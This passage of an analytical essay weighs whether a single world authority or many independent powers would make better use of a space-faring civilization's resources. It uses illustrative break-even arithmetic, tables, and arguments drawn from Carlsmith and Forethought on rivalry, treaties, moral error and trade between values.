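These premises show that a singleton would have more resources left, but not that the world would be better under one. A dictator who keeps 98 units and spends them on himself may do less good than ten free societies that keep 95. The argument also needs a premise about how well each world uses its resources.

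### The missing premise

Let q be the value a singleton gets from each unit of resources, divided by the value a pluralistic world gets from one. If q is 1, both use resources equally well. If total value is the amount of resources times the value of each unit, a singleton wins only if

q(1 − o) > 1 − d.

This is simple accounting for illustration, not a published result. With o at 2%, q must exceed 0.97 when d is 5%, but only 0.10 when d is 90%. The table gives the lowest q at which a singleton breaks even, using estimates of d from the earlier models and running costs of 0.5% for the light singleton and 5.1% for the heavy-handed one.

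| Source of the waste | d | o = 0.5% | o = 2% | o = 5.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient powers, defender's advantage k = 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.004 | 1.019 | 1.053 |
| Two patient powers, k = 100 | 1% | 0.995 | 1.010 | 1.043 |
| Today's military spending | 2.5% | 0.980 | 0.995 | 1.027 |
| Two rivals, a tenth of output exposed | 5% | 0.955 | 0.969 | 1.001 |
| Two powers racing for a galaxy as large as their own | 25% | 0.754 | 0.765 | 0.790 |
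| Ten rivals, all output exposed | 90% | 0.101 | 0.102 | 0.105 |

In the first four rows, a singleton that got 5% less value from each unit would be worse than separate powers, whichever running cost applied. Nobody can estimate the value of a whole political order that precisely, so when rivalry wastes little, the savings can't show whether a single world order is justified. In the last row, the savings could outweigh the harm from very bad government.

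The value of q can include the risk of a terrible ruler. Suppose a singleton has a probability p of falling under a ruler who makes its resources worthless, and otherwise uses them as well as separate powers would. Then q is 1 − p on average. If o is 2%, the singleton has the higher expected value only when p is below about 3% for a d of 5%, or below about 90% for a d of 90%. Separate powers can have terrible rulers too, so p should include only the extra risk from having a singleton.

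### The case for one authority

Supporters of a singleton can argue that q is probably at least 1. A light singleton handles security and leaves most other decisions to the societies below it, so those societies have little reason to use their resources worse than independent powers would.

A singleton could also limit selection for power-maximizing agents, which separate powers may be unable to do. In the earlier example of two lineages that grow at different rates, the world lost 76%, 25% or 4% of its value to selection, depending on how much the faster lineage's resources were worth. A singleton that prevented the whole loss would have a q of 4.2, 1.33 or 1.04, respectively. Even a q of 1.04 is enough in every cell of the table except two for the heavy-handed singleton.

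Separate powers may also neglect things that all of them want. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), from the research group Forethought, defines a moral public good as something many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose ten equal powers each have one unit to spend, and each power values a unit at 1 if it is spent on that power and at 0.2 if anyone spends it on the shared good. A power acting alone spends its unit on itself and gets 1, but if all ten spent theirs on the shared good, each would get 2. A singleton could prevent this loss with a tax. The loss involves no weapons, so it isn't counted in d.

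This is a strong case, but its two halves are in tension. The claim that q is at least 1 assumes that the singleton leaves people alone, but controlling selection might require it to regulate how its provinces grow, reproduce and launch ships. That would raise o and could lower q. The gain from controlling selection is also separate from the savings, since someone who feared power-maximizing agents enough would want a singleton even if rivalry wasted nothing.

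### What agreements could save instead

The powers might eliminate much of the waste without any authority above them. Suppose an agreement ends nine-tenths of it, and inspection costs almost nothing compared with arms, as it does today. If d was 5%, the remaining waste is 0.5%, and a singleton that costs 2% to run is justified only if q is above 1.015. If d was 90%, the remaining waste is 9%, and the lowest acceptable q rises from 0.10 to 0.93.

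The savings argument looks strongest where rivals waste the most, but those rivals also have the most to gain from a treaty. The right figure for d is therefore the waste that would remain after the best agreement the powers could reach.

The savings from an agreement are uncertain. News of cheating travels slowly between stars, and a race for unclaimed space may be over before anyone can respond to a violation. Power-maximizing agents would have no reason to sign. An agreement might prevent nearly all the waste among ordinary powers and still fail completely with one neighbor.

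A treaty that no party could leave, with inspectors and reliable penalties, would also come close to being a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition. Supporters of agreements and supporters of a singleton still disagree about whether anyone should be able to overrule a power that breaks the rules.

### Where defense is strong

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks defense will probably dominate in space in most respects, and puts the chance at perhaps 80%. On this view, letting power-maximizing agents compete without restraint would lose about 20% of the value of the future in expectation.

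That arithmetic assumes such agents destroy everything if defense is weak and nothing if it is strong, but both assumptions are doubtful. Power-maximizing agents could still take unclaimed space when strong defenses protect settled space, and a world they controlled might have some value. If 10% of the value is lost when defense is strong and 70% when it is weak, the expected loss is 22%, so the commenter's figure could be roughly right for different reasons.

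The commenter relies mainly on distance, but worries about efficient structures that can't dodge attacks and about weapons that start chain reactions. The commenter puts the chance that someone could trigger vacuum decay at around 40%, citing the views of well-informed people. The survey of physicists implies roughly 9%.

An expected loss of 20% would also justify a good deal of control. A singleton with an o of 2% that prevented the whole loss would need a q of only 0.82. The commenter doesn't propose a singleton, but agrees that serious precautions would be necessary if defense turned out to be weak, and also while its strength was uncertain.

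It might be better to wait until someone knows whether defense is strong. Suppose q is 0.9 and free competition is harmless if defense is strong but ruinous otherwise. Permanent pluralism is then worth 0.80 on average and a permanent singleton 0.88, while waiting and creating a singleton only if necessary is worth 0.98. But this works only if someone finds out before settlers have scattered at close to the speed of light, after which it is too late to create a single authority. A temporary ban on distant launches would keep the choice open, but somebody would have to enforce it on every power.

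### Stagnation and the wrong values

Carlsmith distinguishes how bad unrestrained competition would be from what trying to restrain it would produce. People who favor central control tend to picture the version they would design, but may get a different one. He worries about totalitarian rule, but also about incompetence, a uniform culture and an end to exploration. He compares this with guilds and monopolies that keep newcomers out. He also doubts whether restraint would work, because competition goes on at every level of a society, and shutting it all down could leave nothing able to change.

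Temporary stagnation in technology would matter less than a permanent moral mistake. A civilization that lasts a billion years and reaches maturity a thousand years late loses a millionth of its time. If it made a moral mistake that lost 10% of its value and never corrected it, the loss would equal 100 million years at full value.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines whether people with power would eventually agree on what is good and act on it. It argues that a global dictator is unlikely to do so, even with superintelligent advisers, although a surprising number of readers of earlier drafts thought one would under the right conditions. A ruler might choose advisers who take his present views for granted, as politicians do now, or might learn what is good and not care. People who think carefully from different starting points may also reach very different conclusions.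 Even two people who decided that only happiness matters would have to agree on which experiences are happiest, including kinds that nobody has had yet.

The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-wrote the essay, now thinks that if humanity survives, the future will achieve on average 5% to 10% of its possible value. He used to put the figure below 1%. These are rough personal estimates, but if they are roughly right, using resources better could multiply the value of the future ten or twenty times, while ending a 5% waste would raise it by about 5%.

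The more people share power, the more likely it is that at least one of them holds the values that would turn out best. Suppose one person in a million holds those values. A ruler chosen at random has a one-in-a-million chance of holding them, and a council of a thousand has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including anyone who does. A hundred million voters would include about a hundred such people. Including all eight billion people would raise the number to about 8,000 but leave their share unchanged.

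Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) uses similar reasoning to conclude that avoiding one-person rule matters much more than including every country. If the first project to build an AI with general human-level abilities gains such a lead that it becomes a world government in practice, Forethought tentatively favors a coalition of democracies over a global democracy. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join such a project.

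Two of its other suggestions are relevant to any singleton. The initial arrangement should have a time limit, after which its members must renegotiate it, because nobody yet knows how to design a good world government. Each country's voting weight should also be fixed, because if every person had a vote and populations could grow very quickly, the fastest-growing country could take control. Without a rule like this, selection for growth would continue inside the singleton. But fixed weights would become unfair as populations changed.

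Carlsmith takes a middle position. He expects coordination to prevent many wasteful races, but thinks the best futures would still require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least competition from power-maximizing agents, even though restraining it carries risks. When a listener remarked that this sounded like what liberal democracies already do to markets, Carlsmith agreed that he wasn't departing much from that. He calls for targeted limits, which needn't come from one authority in charge of everything.

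Another listener asked what would happen if a civilization that had restrained itself met aliens that had not. Carlsmith conceded that the civilization would lose or get caught in an arms race. He guesses that no aliens are within reach, because life is probably very rare. If he is wrong, a singleton would still have to spend resources on defense, so it would save less.

### If extra resources add little value

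The formula assumes that twice the resources produce twice the value. Many people would disagree, and for them the waste matters much less. The table compares three views of a civilization that could use 10²² stars. On the first view, value is proportional to resources. On the second, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of value, starting from a single star. On the third, resources beyond one galaxy of 10¹⁰ stars add no value.

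| Resources lost | Value lost if proportional | Value lost if each tenfold increase counts equally | Value lost if one galaxy is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.6% | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 4.5% | 0 |
| 99.9999% | 99.9999% | 27% | 0 |

On the second and third views, the savings from ending rivalry almost disappear. The harm a bad singleton could do remains as large as ever. Suppose ten independent powers each have a 10% chance of coming under terrible rule, and a singleton has the same chance. On the proportional view the two worlds are equal, since each loses a tenth on average. If one well-run power is enough for nearly all possible value, the pluralistic world fails only if all ten go wrong, which has a chance of one in ten billion. The singleton still fails one time in ten. (The ten risks wouldn't really be independent, because powers copy each other.)

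Views on which value levels off don't all favor pluralism, though, because bad things may not level off in the same way. Forethought points out that powers with different values can threaten each other with acts that one side finds terrible and the other doesn't mind. A power that cares little about animals could threaten to torment them unless its neighbor pays. If resources used to carry out threats do 20 times as much harm as ordinary resources do good, using 1% of all resources this way cancels about a fifth of the good in the world.

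A singleton might be able to forbid such threats. Forethought thinks it is worth preventing them even if that takes a lot of effort, but doubts that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably did so, or that such a system would last. A singleton controlled by the wrong faction could make the threats itself.

People's wants also may not level off. Forethought argues that as people become millions of times richer, they will spend a larger share of their money on the wants that take longest to satisfy. One of these could be helping others, but some people may want galaxies as collector's items or ever more shrines to themselves. The world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, while their wealth of about $16 trillion would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Even if most people would be content with one galaxy, the few who would not could still compete for the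 rest.

### Trade between different values

These differences create opportunities for trade. In Forethought's example, most people want a pleasant future by ordinary standards, and a smaller group wants as much total happiness as possible. The first group could take the Milky Way and leave every other galaxy they can reach to the second. With 10²² stars in total and 10¹⁰ in each galaxy, the second group gives up only about a trillionth of the stars. Both groups get nearly everything they want, a far larger gain than the few percent they might save on arms.

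Two groups with different goals can also gain by using the same resources for both. Suppose each group controls half the resources, and one cares only about bliss while the other cares only about wisdom. Apart, each gets half of what it could get from the whole. If they instead devote everything to a society of people who are both blissful and wise, and each group considers that society 80% as good as its own ideal, each gets 80%, which is 60% more than it would get apart. If both groups consider the shared society less than half as good as their own ideals, they do better apart.

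Forethought expects little gain from compromise when two groups each want as much as possible of something very specific, because the result is unlikely to be good by either group's standard. Similar views can be the hardest to reconcile. Two religious groups that both value worship but disagree about which god to worship may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

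If trade matters this much, concentrated power is a problem even when the ruler means well, because nobody can bargain for a value that no one in power holds. A singleton run by majority vote could also exclude some values by banning things that a minority values highly and the majority doesn't care about. Independent powers are more likely to keep many values represented, but they need some way to enforce their bargains and prevent threats. Forethought suggests that superintelligent AI could make unbreakable contracts, which would remove one reason for having an authority above the independent powers.

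The timing of a bargain could matter as much as who enforces it. Forethought notes that an early bargain might give some people most of what they want, while modest resources would still satisfy them. Once they are very rich and have met those wants, any that remain may grow with every extra star, and the same bargain would no longer satisfy them.
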